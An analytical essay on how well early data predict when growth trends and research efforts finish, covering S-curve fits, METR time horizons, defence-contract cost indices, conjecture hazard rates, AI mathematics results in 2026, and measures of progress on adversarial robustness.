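Early fits usually predict that growth will level off too soon and too low. Sandberg and colleagues found that they tend to put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. In another of their simulated epidemics, each later forecast gave a later inflection point, until the real one arrived. Modis reports the same bias from some 15,000 to 20,000 fits of his own. A fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and noisier data make this worse.

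Modis compensates for low ceiling estimates by fitting several curves, usually giving recent data more weight in some of them, and choosing the highest plausible ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless the obstacles to growth are likely to appear early.

Knowing something about the process, such as its growth rate, also helps. Sandberg and colleagues estimated the ceiling of an S-curve from five noisy points before its inflection, and repeated this 500 times. The true ceiling was 1. Their average estimate was 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they treated it as known. But this was an easy test, because they had restricted the estimate to between 0 and 2, and the midpoint of that range is the true ceiling.

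Many forecasts of epidemics and oil production have failed in this way. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 used a logistic model to predict that COVID-19 would infect 14.12 million people worldwide, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, conclude that nobody can calculate an epidemic's turning point with certainty before it happens. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues point out that forecasters kept announcing an imminent world peak for decades while production rose.

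Modis's own record is better, though mixed. In 1985 he fitted an S-curve to sales of the VAX 11/750, a minicomputer, and concluded that sales were coming to an end. In *Prediction*, Modis (1992) says that most marketers at the manufacturer objected strongly and planned to revive sales with advertising and new packaging. Sales over the next three years matched the curve. However, quarterly sales had already dropped when he made the forecast, so his data probably reached past the inflection point, where S-curves are much more reliable. His forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years, within the error he expected.

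Modis's 2007 article also shows how much these forecasts depend on judgement. An S-curve fitted to Microsoft's revenue gave a very different forecast from one fitted to its cumulative revenue. Modis preferred the cumulative curve and thought Microsoft might have filled about half of its niche, which would mean that revenue was near its peak. Revenue has since grown several-fold, even after adjusting for inflation. He had allowed for an exception if Microsoft changed so much that it became a different "species". Its move into cloud computing might qualify, but a forecaster who can invoke that exception afterwards can explain away almost any failed forecast.

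The same error has occurred with AI benchmarks. One analyst fitted logistic and similar curves to four rankings of AI models, including SWE-bench Verified, and every curve levelled off below 80%. The analyst suspected that the fits were too low, because they implied that more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible, while Epoch AI had estimated that only 5–10% were faulty. The best score on SWE-bench Verified has since reached 95.5%, so Epoch AI's estimate was a better guide to the ceiling than the curves were.

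People also predict slowdowns too early without fitting a curve. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reproduces A. E. Hoekstra's chart of solar power forecasts from the International Energy Agency's annual World Energy Outlook. Successive editions predicted that installations would level off or fall slightly, but installations kept growing. The agency bases its scenarios on assumptions about policy, so these misses aren't evidence against logistic fits in particular. They do show that forecasters can repeat an error for years despite having a chance to correct it in each new edition. Alexander finds the same pattern in United Nations forecasts, which kept predicting that birth rates would fall more slowly in countries where they were declining.

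### The S-curve fitted to METR's time horizons

Alexander ranks a February 2026 paper about AI first among such errors. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argued that METR's data did not support exponential growth. It fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper. METR had fitted the same kind of curve to data up to March 2025 and found an inflection point far in the future. The two fits illustrate METR's explanation that small differences in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes".

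Ge and colleagues' S-curve fitted past data more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27.37 against 339.93. The units appear to be minutes squared, which would make the typical misses about 5 and 18 minutes. Both errors were measured on the data used to fit the curves, and the S-curve had three adjustable parameters while the exponential had two.

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so we can estimate where this one levels off. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's horizons as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released that April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The curve was therefore at about 1 hour 45 minutes at its inflection point on 6 June, which puts the ceiling at roughly three and a half hours.

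Models were already past that level. METR had added Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date. Eleven days after that date, it added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. By November, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, more than ten times the ceiling.

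METR's original seven-month trend was also too slow. Continued from GPT-5's level, it would have predicted a time horizon of about eight hours by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was out. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon was about five times that long, and about twelve times what the S-curve predicted. The later models count heavily against the S-curve, but they don't show that the old exponential was a good forecast.

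#### How the choice of error produced the bend

Ge and colleagues chose the curve that minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, while METR fits a straight line to the horizon's logarithm. The first method gives much more weight to models with long horizons. Nguyen and Fithian give GPT-4's horizon as 4 minutes, and GPT-5's was 137 minutes, so a 10% error is 0.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 13.7 minutes for GPT-5. After squaring, the GPT-5 error counts more than 1,000 times as much, whereas on a logarithmic scale the two errors count equally.

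The fit therefore depended almost entirely on the last few models. Predicting one minute for a model whose true horizon was two seconds, a thirtyfold error, would add less than 1 to the sum of squares. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the horizon rose by roughly the same number of minutes each month. A logistic curve looks like a steep straight line only near its middle, so the best fit put the inflection point in that period.

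Squared error in minutes is a reasonable measure for someone who cares how many minutes the forecast is off by. But it is a poor way to tell exponential growth from other kinds. The evidence for an exponential is that the horizon grew by similar factors over many years, and this measure gives the early years almost no weight.

The paper's error figures are a poor way to compare models, as one of its own results shows. Ge and colleagues also built a model with separate exponentials for a system's basic ability and its reasoning. This model includes METR's single exponential as a special case, so it could not have done worse if both had been fitted the same way. Its error was 2,874.67, more than eight times that of METR's curve, because they fitted it to success and failure on individual tasks and then scored it in minutes. They acknowledge that differences in fitting method make such comparisons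 unfair.

#### What the authors intended

Ge and colleagues write that they aimed to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to produce a rigorous forecast of their own, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. Alexander's ranking is harsh on a paper with that aim. But the paper also states that the data do not support exponential growth even in the short term, and it concludes that growth is plateauing or possibly linear. Results from later models contradicted those stronger claims, but not the weaker claim that 15 data points can't rule out a plateau.

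The paper's other argument is independent of the single S-curve. It treats ability as the product of several technologies, each with its own S-curve, where a new one starts growing quickly as the previous one slows. Ge and colleagues prove that the product can then keep growing at close to an exponential pace until the final technology passes its inflection point, after which it levels off. On this view, the long exponential came first from larger models trained on more data and then from training models to reason, and it will end unless another technology arrives.

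They also fitted this version, which put the inflection point for basic ability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. The results reported that November show no sign of flattening, since horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months. METR had added longer tasks to its suite by then, so the new figures aren't strictly comparable with the old. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Another breakthrough may also have arrived in time to prevent the slowdown. Because the theory allows for this, it is hard to refute and of little use for dating a slowdown unless someone can forecast breakthroughs.

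### Trends that did stop

Some long trends have ended in the way Ge and colleagues describe. Alexander gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets, with each new one taking over as the last reached its limits. The record has stood at about 3,500 km/h since 1976. Someone who then expected it to double only every twenty years would have forecast almost 20,000 km/h for 2026.

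An S-curve fitted to early aircraft speeds would probably not have shown where progress would stop, because it would have predicted a ceiling during the propeller age. Alexander suggests that an engineer could have worked out the top speed of the last technology, and an economist could have seen that nobody would pay to develop the next one. The engineer's answer alone would not have been enough, because faster aircraft were physically possible.

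AI forecasts that extend an exponential face the same danger. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold each year. Starting from a working week, it would reach a whole career, about 80,000 hours, in a little over three years, and 200 million years of work in ten. Nobody could test a horizon that long, and it may not mean anything. At some point the growth has to slow or the measure has to stop making sense, but the data so far don't show when.

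*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicts a slowdown from a stated cause instead of from the shape of the curve. It attributes the tenfold annual growth to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. Spending on reinforcement learning could grow very quickly while it was a small part of the total, but once it makes up a sizable share, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. The analysis therefore predicts that slower progress will return in 2026 or 2027. The 3.6-month doubling reported in November 2026 is still almost exactly tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by then. If reinforcement learning comes to dominate spending and the pace still doesn't drop, that will show that the proposed cause was wrong.

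### Expecting a trend to last as long again

Alexander proposes that people who don't know what drives a trend should, by default, expect it to continue for about as long as it has already lasted, a rule of thumb known as Lindy's law. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which gives seven more years, and puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%.

These numbers follow from a simple formula. If a trend has lasted *a* years, the chance that it ends within the next *r* years is

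*r* / (*a* + *r*).

With *a* = 7 and *r* = 2, this is 2/9, or 22%. The chance reaches one half when *r* equals *a*, so the median is seven years. (The average is infinite under this formula.) The range is so wide that it hardly counts as a forecast. There is a 10% chance that the trend ends within about nine months, and a 10% chance that it lasts more than another 63 years.

The rule is the linear rule with the fraction complete set to one half, so it forecasts a total lifetime of twice the trend's current age. One half is the median when the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the trend's actual lifetime. If a trend lasts forty years, the forecast will be too short for the first twenty and too long for the last twenty, so a forecast made at a random moment is equally likely to err either way. But people tend to ask about trends when growth has become dramatic or seems to be faltering,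 not at random moments.

The estimate also depends on the start date. Alexander calls 2019 somewhat arbitrary, and his version of the rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape. Ho and colleagues found that the pace of progress roughly doubled in spring 2024. Counting from then, the trend was about two years old in mid-2026, so the chance of another change within two years was 50%, compared with 22% when counting from 2019. The rule doesn't predict whether the next change will be a slowdown or another acceleration.

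The rule that a trend will last about as long again as it already has gets mixed results on the trends in this section. For solar power, it would have beaten the forecasts of an immediate slowdown. In 1976, it would have predicted that airspeed, which had been rising for some seventy years, would rise for about another seventy, just as the rise stopped. In early 2024, METR's seven-month doubling trend was five years old, so the rule would have predicted that it would last until 2029, but the pace picked up within months. Three cases are too few to show whether the rule's probabilities are right, and people picked these cases because they were striking.

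Sandberg and colleagues add that the argument applies to time, not to the level reached. An S-curve is near zero or near its ceiling most of the time and passes quickly through the middle. So even if a process has a good chance of being halfway through its lifetime, it is unlikely to be at half its final level. Yet early fits tend to put the ceiling at twice the current level, which assumes that the process is at half its final level.

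Alexander's rule is most useful as an argument against overconfidence. Someone who treats AI progress as a mystery has no grounds for expecting it to stop this year. That is no reason to prefer the rule to a forecast that models the causes, and Alexander himself thinks understanding the process is the better method.

### Can METR's data separate the curves?

In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the statistician Jonas Moss fitted four curves to METR's existing data and found that they described it almost equally well. One was a straight line in ability, which means exponential growth in the time horizon. Two others, a quadratic and a power law, could accelerate, and the last levelled off at a ceiling. Moss estimated each task's difficulty along with each curve, so tasks of the same length didn't have to be equally hard.

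The curves' forecasts were far apart. The table shows the average date at which each curve reaches a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals in brackets. Moss uses 125 years as a possible threshold for an AI that could automate programming.

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) |
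| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| With a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

The choice of curve changes the later date by two and a half years, or postpones it indefinitely if there is a ceiling. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimated date barely differed from what Moss had assumed beforehand, so the data contained almost no information about it.

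A member of METR's staff objected that Moss had used only METR's newer results, which leave out the oldest models. The staff member expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit best over the whole period since 2019. Moss added the older models and still found little difference in how well the four curves fitted, though none of them captured the change of pace in 2024 well. So Moss's conclusion held up, at least among single smooth curves. Epoch AI's comparison found clear evidence of acceleration in time horizons, but it tested forecasts a few months ahead and allowed a separate trend for reasoning models. Data can show that growth has sped up without showing which curve it will follow for the next five years.

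The recent growth rate is much better established. Moss estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats human completion times, including people's failed attempts and tasks that nobody finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, and a plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would move a forecast date by only about four months, so uncertainty about the curve's shape matters far more.

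GPT-6 Astra's horizon is a working week, so the horizon could still level off before one month, a level that Moss's curve with a ceiling almost never reached. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass a month of work in spring 2027.

Forecasters would also get little warning of a ceiling. On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls by the same percentage as the fraction complete, so it is down 20% when the process is 20% complete. Moss's interval for the doubling time extends about 15% either side of the central estimate, so a drop much smaller than 20% would be hard to notice. From 20% complete, the curve reaches its inflection point in two of the original doubling times, or about seven months at the current pace.

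## Do large projects and open research problems finish when early progress suggests?

Most research has no score that a forecaster could fit a curve to, so the evidence has to come from other work whose outcome we know. In defence contracting, managers price every task before work starts. Scientists on the Human Genome Project set out to read all human DNA and could count how much they had read. Mathematicians know exactly what would settle a conjecture (a statement they suspect is true but haven't proved), but they usually can't tell how close they are.

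### Contracts with a price on every task

Large contractors track progress with earned value, which is the work done so far, priced at what the budget allowed for it. Suppose a contractor with a budget of $100 million has finished tasks budgeted at $20 million but has spent $25 million on them. The earned value is $20 million, so the project is 20% complete. The cost performance index is

earned value / actual cost,

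which is 0.8 here, so each dollar has bought 80 cents' worth of planned work. If the rest goes equally badly, the final cost will be

actual cost + (budget − earned value) / index,

or 25 + 80/0.8, which is $125 million. The formula simplifies to the actual cost divided by the fraction complete. It is the linear rule with money in place of time.

Pentagon officials had long believed that this forecast becomes reliable early. Christensen's *An Analysis of Cost Overruns on Defense Acquisition Contracts* reports their observation, based on more than 500 contracts, that a contract over budget at 15% complete is highly unlikely to recover. In *Cost Performance Index Stability*, Christensen and Heise (1993) tested whether the cost performance index stays stable, using 155 US defence contracts for everything from torpedoes to software. They called the index stable from a given point if its highest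 and lowest values from then on differed by less than 0.2. By that test, the index was stable from 20% complete on 134 contracts, and from 50% complete on 153.

The index usually drifted down after it settled, so Christensen and Heise treat the forecast as a minimum for the final cost. Managers can use the index to check whether a budget is still realistic. When the Navy's A-12 bomber was 48% complete, its index was 0.76, which implied a final cost about a third over budget. To finish within budget, the contractor would have needed to work 60% more efficiently, with an index of 1.22 on the remaining work. The government cancelled the contract in January 1991.

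A "stable" index can still allow large forecast errors. In the $100 million example, the index could fall from 0.8 to just above 0.6 and still count as stable, but the final cost would be almost $167 million instead of the forecast $125 million.

Some of the stability is also arithmetic, because the index is a running total and each new month changes it less than the one before. When Christensen and Heise calculated the index from only the latest three months of work, it was stable over the second half of just 6% of contracts. With six months of work, the figure was 32%. Even a small change in the running total can mean a large change in the remaining cost. Suppose a contract is half complete with an index of 0.8, and the remaining work has an index of 0.7. The final index is 0.75, but the remaining work costs 14% more than a forecast based on 0.8. A forecast of the remaining cost or time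 therefore has a larger percentage error than the change in the index suggests.

### Later tests, and schedules

Later writers turned the 1993 result into a general rule, often changing the claim. Petter, Ritschel and White (2015), in *Stability Properties in Department of Defense Contracts*, found three definitions of stability in use and applied all three to 209 defence contracts. One was the original test. Under another, which many handbooks had adopted in some form, the index is stable if its final value is within 0.1 of its value at 20% complete.

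Petter and colleagues also tested schedules, using an index based on time. The traditional index, which divides the work done by the work planned to date, ends at 1 for every finished project, however late, because all the planned work eventually gets done. If a team has taken ten months to do what the plan expected in eight, its time-based index is 0.8, and a project planned to last 30 months should take 37.5.

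| Index and test | Contracts stable from 20% complete | Contracts stable from 50% complete | Point at which 80% of contracts are stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, range under 0.2 | 83% | 95% | 20% complete |
| Cost, final value within 0.1 | 56% | 76% | 55% complete |
| Schedule, range under 0.2 | 82% | 89% | 20% complete |
| Schedule, final value within 0.1 | 58% | 70% | 75% complete |

The original result therefore held up, but the popular version of the rule failed on nearly half of the contracts. When contracts were 20% complete, schedules were at least as predictable as costs, but they stabilized much more slowly after that.

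Even these figures overstate how well the method works, because Petter and colleagues, like earlier researchers, left out contracts whose managers had given up on the original budget and set a new one. They excluded 165 of their initial 822 contracts for this reason, and they say there is no way to predict which contracts will need a new budget. Someone making a forecast when a contract is 20% complete therefore also faces a sizeable risk that the original budget will be replaced.

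The rule did worse outside defence. Petter and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Henderson and Zwikael of 45 smaller projects in information technology and construction in Britain, Israel and Australia. By the within-0.1 test, the cost index often settled only after a project was 80% complete, and the schedule index also settled very late. Small projects have fewer tasks, so one bad task may shift the total more.

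Projects that develop something new are closer to research than those that build more of an existing design, and their costs are harder to forecast. In *Analyzing stability of estimates at completion for long duration development efforts*, Vuu, Ritschel and colleagues (2025) studied 27 defence contract efforts and found that forecasts came within 10% of the final cost only once the work was about 70% complete. Two earlier studies of defence contracts in general put that point at 50% and 55%. Vuu and colleagues also found that the forecast based on the cost index was too low for most of a project's life.

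Large projects tend to run into trouble late. According to the Defense Acquisition Research Journal (2023), an average of 85% of the cost growth in 21 completed aircraft programmes came in the second half of the planned development schedule, so early overruns could not have revealed most of it. Costs may grow late because many faults appear only when engineers put the parts together and test them.

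A research agenda resembles these contracts only if its authors listed the work and estimated the effort for each item before starting. If they did, the long development projects are the best comparison, and judging by them, the linear forecast is probably optimistic until the work is well past halfway.

### The Human Genome Project

The linear rule would have been far too pessimistic about the Human Genome Project, which started in 1990 with a plan to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA by 2005. By the autumn of 1998, its laboratories had finished about 6%. Under the linear rule, the project would have taken 133 years and finished in the 2120s. The laboratories had a working draft of about 90% by June 2000 and declared the sequence complete in April 2003, two years ahead of the original plan.

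The early figure was low largely by design. In the first years the laboratories mapped the chromosomes, practised on smaller genomes such as yeast, and worked on making sequencing faster and cheaper. They began reading human DNA on a large scale only near the end, when they had better machines and were racing a private company, Celera. Four doublings are enough to go from 6% to 96%. A forecast based on the trend in the cost of reading each letter would have been much more accurate than one based on the share finished.

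The date also depends on what counts as finished. The 2003 sequence covered about 99% of the part of the genome that holds most of the genes, but missed about 8% of the whole genome, mainly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time couldn't handle. Researchers published a sequence without those gaps in 2022, so by that standard the work took 32 years instead of 13.

The genome project is an encouraging case for a research group that spends its early years building tools, but a group that is stuck can also say it is building tools. Outsiders could check the genome project's claim because the cost per letter was falling and the number of letters was known. Forecasters would need a similar measure of an agenda's tools before they could dismiss the fact that little of the agenda is complete.

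### Problems that are solved all at once

A conjecture has no fraction complete. It is open until someone proves or disproves it. A forecaster can instead use a hazard rate, which is the chance that someone solves a problem in the next year, given that it is still open. If the hazard *h* is the same every year, the share of problems still open after *t* years is

e^(−*ht*),

and half of them will have been solved after ln 2/*h* years.

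In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, written for AI Impacts, Bergal (2020) used conjectures listed on Wikipedia to estimate how long conjectures take to be resolved. The analysis used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, which also counts the time that unsolved conjectures have been open, so the hardest problems aren't left out. The data closely fitted a constant chance of resolution of about 0.59% a year, which corresponds to a half-life of 117 years.

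If the hazard is constant, a problem's age doesn't affect its chance of being solved. A conjecture posed five years ago and one posed 150 years ago both have about a 6% chance of being solved in the next decade, and both will remain open for another 169 years on average. Under Lindy's law, the newer one would have an even chance of being solved within five years.

How long conjectures stay open varies widely around the average. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists dates for several famous ones. The Adams conjecture stayed open for eight years, from 1963 to 1971, and the Heawood conjecture for 78, from 1890 to 1968.

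The hazard, or yearly chance that an open conjecture is solved, is also uncertain. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, also used Wikipedia's list, with 60 solved conjectures and 84 open ones. They estimated a hazard of 1% a year, which gives a half-life of 69 years, but three other distributions fitted the data about as well as one with a constant hazard. They also doubted that one rate could describe several centuries, because the number of mathematicians had grown so much.

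Both estimates probably understate how quickly mathematicians solve ordinary problems. Bergal points out that very hard conjectures may be more likely to become well known, and Hisano and Sornette suspect that the list is missing many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to solve. A half-life of 70 to 117 years is therefore likely to be too long for a research agenda, which will mostly contain problems nobody outside the field has heard of.

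Hisano and Sornette used their rate of 1% a year to estimate a 41% chance that someone would solve P versus NP, a central problem in computer science, by 2024. Nobody solved it by then. An earlier estimate, based on just 18 problems that had all been solved, was about 50%. The 41% seems to be the wrong probability to use. It equals 1 − e^(−0.53), the chance that a problem posed in 1971 is solved within 53 years, but by 2012 P versus NP had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years. At the same rate, the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 years was only about 11%.

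### What partial results say about the date

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, shows how misleading a percentage can be for such a problem. It says that every zero of the zeta function with a real part between 0 and 1 has a real part of exactly 1/2. A zero is an input at which the function equals zero. The answer determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

In August 2026 an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude raised the share of the Riemann zeta function's nontrivial zeros proved to have a real part of 1/2 from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution. Even a proof for 100% of the zeros wouldn't have been enough, because there are infinitely many of them and exceptions could be too rare to affect the percentage.

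In October an OpenAI model proved that no nontrivial zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the result ruled out a quarter of the region where exceptions to the Riemann hypothesis could be. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a thin sliver whose width shrinks towards zero. Ruling out the whole region would prove the hypothesis, because every nontrivial zero would then have to lie on the centre line.

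On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a complete proof, found with Claude. The table applies the linear rule to each partial result, counting from 1859.

| Partial result | Apparent fraction complete | Implied date of completion |
|---|---|---|
| 41.6% of zeros on the line (before August 2026) | 42% | 2260 |
| 67.2% of zeros on the line (August 2026) | 67% | 2107 |
| A quarter of the region ruled out (October 2026) | 25% | 2527 |

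The last of these forecasts, made six weeks before the proof, was wrong by five centuries. An expert's reaction to the October result was a better clue than any of the percentages. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) quotes the mathematician Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined that anyone could prove that result without also proving the hypothesis.

The August result was useful evidence too, because it showed that an AI model could now produce a new idea in an area where people had struggled. The mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that there was no path from the result's methods to the full hypothesis. He may well be right, but the result was still a reason to raise the hazard for every problem in the area. When a research group announces a partial result, a forecaster can ask whether it shortens the remaining work and whether it shows that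 the people or tools have improved. Such an improvement can matter even when the result itself doesn't shorten the work.

### How AI changed the rate in 2026

AI solved open problems far faster than the historical rate in the six months that ended with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a well-known claim about distances between points. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August, and in September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The October release had settled many of the Erdős problems on Epoch AI's benchmark.

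Leech and colleagues count 722 papers on 372 problems in that release, out of about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given its model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%. At Bergal's rate, mathematicians would solve about 24 problems a year from a list of 4,000, so the full solutions amount to about ten years of work. Many of the 4,000 were probably easier than the conjectures on Wikipedia, so this comparison is probably too generous to the model. A list of the 500 most important open problems is a closer match, although an AI drew it up. The October results included 90 of those problems, compared with about three a year at the historical rate.

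Those 90 don't establish a new annual rate, because the model had already tried the whole list. It failed to make enough progress on about nine-tenths of the problems, and running it on them again would probably solve far fewer. The chance of an open problem being solved in a given period now seems to jump when developers build a stronger model, then fall once that model has solved what it can. It also depends on how much computing someone is willing to buy. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, so attempts on thousands of problems are affordable. A rate per calendar year made more sense when the number of mathematicians changed slowly.

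Forecasters' estimates were already far above the historical rate, but still too low. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. At the historical rate of 0.59–1% a year for each problem, the chance of solving at least one of the five left after Navier–Stokes within three months was about 1%. One surprise doesn't show that 10% was a bad forecast. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

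The Riemann proof is weaker evidence of a change in the rate than the October release is. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a rival 900-page draft without AI and had shared it with others months earlier. Mathematicians are still working through it, but if it is correct, people would have solved the problem at about the same time anyway. A similar coincidence could not explain the October release, which had hundreds of solutions on one day.

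Mathematics also gives AI an advantage that most research lacks, because a computer can check a proof. Alpöge published the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day. Williams suggests that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming. The new rate is therefore most relevant to the parts of a research agenda that researchers can state as theorems, and much less relevant to questions like whether a training method makes a model honest.

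An agenda that needs several such solutions will also take longer than its first success suggests. Suppose it contains five independent problems, each with Bergal's hazard of 0.59% a year. The first solution takes 34 years on average. Since that is a fifth of the problems, the linear rule gives a total of 169 years. The true average is 385 years, because solutions arrive more slowly as fewer problems remain open. If AI makes the hazard ten times higher, the average falls to 39 years, but the linear rule would still give less than half of that at the first solution.

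## Can progress on a safety research agenda be measured as a fraction?

A few safety agendas have a score with a fixed maximum, such as the share of doctored images that a model still recognises. Others are lists of problems to solve. The rest end only when people agree that a problem is solved, as with making a model honest about things nobody can check. A score gives a fraction and a list gives a rough one, but agendas that depend on agreement have no obvious denominator. Researchers can also get close to a full score without solving the problem it was meant to represent.

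### Robustness to altered images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and horses. The attacker may change each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. Robust accuracy is the share of the 10,000 test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. RobustBench, a leaderboard that applies the same four attacks to every defence, lists an ordinary model that gets 94.8% of unaltered images right and 0% of attacked ones.

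The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers also attack the training images and teach the model to classify the altered versions. The first strong defence of this kind, presented in spring 2018, scores 44.0%. The table lists the record scores from then on and applies the linear rule, with 90% as the finish line because people score roughly that.

| Date | Best robust accuracy | Share of the way from 44% to 90% | Forecast of 90% |
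|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | 59.5% | 34% | Early 2023 |
| October 2020 | 65.9% | 47% | Mid-2023 |
| July 2023 | 70.7% | 58% | Spring 2027 |
| July 2024 | 73.7% | 65% | End of 2027 |
| June 2026 | 73.7% | 65% | Late 2030 |

The early pace was a poor guide to later progress. The record rose by about nine points a year until October 2020 and by about two a year until July 2024, then stopped rising. Extrapolating in log-odds would not have helped much, since in October 2020 it gave a forecast date of late 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked the 2024 model first in June 2026. The record may have stalled partly because researchers moved on to other problems. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 defended models on this leaderboard, none from after 2024.

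A robustness record can fall if someone finds a better attack, unlike the best score on a capability benchmark. One defence from 2021 scored 71.3% on RobustBench's standard attacks but only 64.2% against a stronger one. A forecaster who trusted the higher figure would have thought the field was two years further along than it was. Several defences from 2019 and 2020 score below 1%.

#### The cost of reaching human level

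Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, built the model that holds the record. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of computer-generated images, and fitted the formula

loss = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*,

where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the network, *D* the number of training images, and the other letters constants. The first two terms shrink towards zero as *N* and *D* grow. *E* is the loss that would remain however much anyone spent, and it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

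The record model took a little over 10²¹ operations to train. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human level with the same methods would take about 10³⁰, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. If the budget grew tenfold every year, that would take about nine years, and it is hard to see who would pay for it. The formula predicted results on image sets that the researchers had not used to fit it, and the settings derived from it beat the previous record. But the estimate for human level extrapolates the formula across nine powers of ten, which is a very long way.

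Fitted ceilings are often too low, so it helps that the team also tested people. Three of its members were tested on the 2,629 attacked images that the record model got wrong. Assuming that people would get all the other images right, their average score was 90.5%, close to the fitted ceiling. The team judged 727 images invalid because the attacks had changed them so much that they no longer showed the object on their label. Leaving these out raises the model's score from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human score to 96.5%. The model is then closer to a perfect score, but its score is still about 82% of the human one, almost the same as before.

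Human-level robustness on this test wouldn't make models secure. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call resistance to such small changes necessary but not sufficient, and describe even this "toy" problem as largely unsolved. The score also leaves out the accuracy that defended models lose on unaltered images. Bunzel finds that they average 87.5% on these images, about 7.6 points below ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

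Much of the field now studies jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a language model's safeguards. Rando and colleagues see no natural limit on what an attacker may type and no formal definition of a harmful answer. Researchers usually ask another language model to judge the answers, so a defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can score almost perfectly and still fail wherever the judge fails. Developers also update their models without notice, so a score from last year may be for a model that no longer exists.

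### Getting a strong model to outdo its teacher

If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them without being able to check all their answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a stand-in for this problem, with a small model as the supervisor. The small model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers train a stronger model on those labels. They also train a copy of the strong model on the correct labels, to see how well it can do. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

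(student − supervisor) / (best − supervisor),

where each word stands for that model's score. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy with correct labels 90%, PGR is 0.5.

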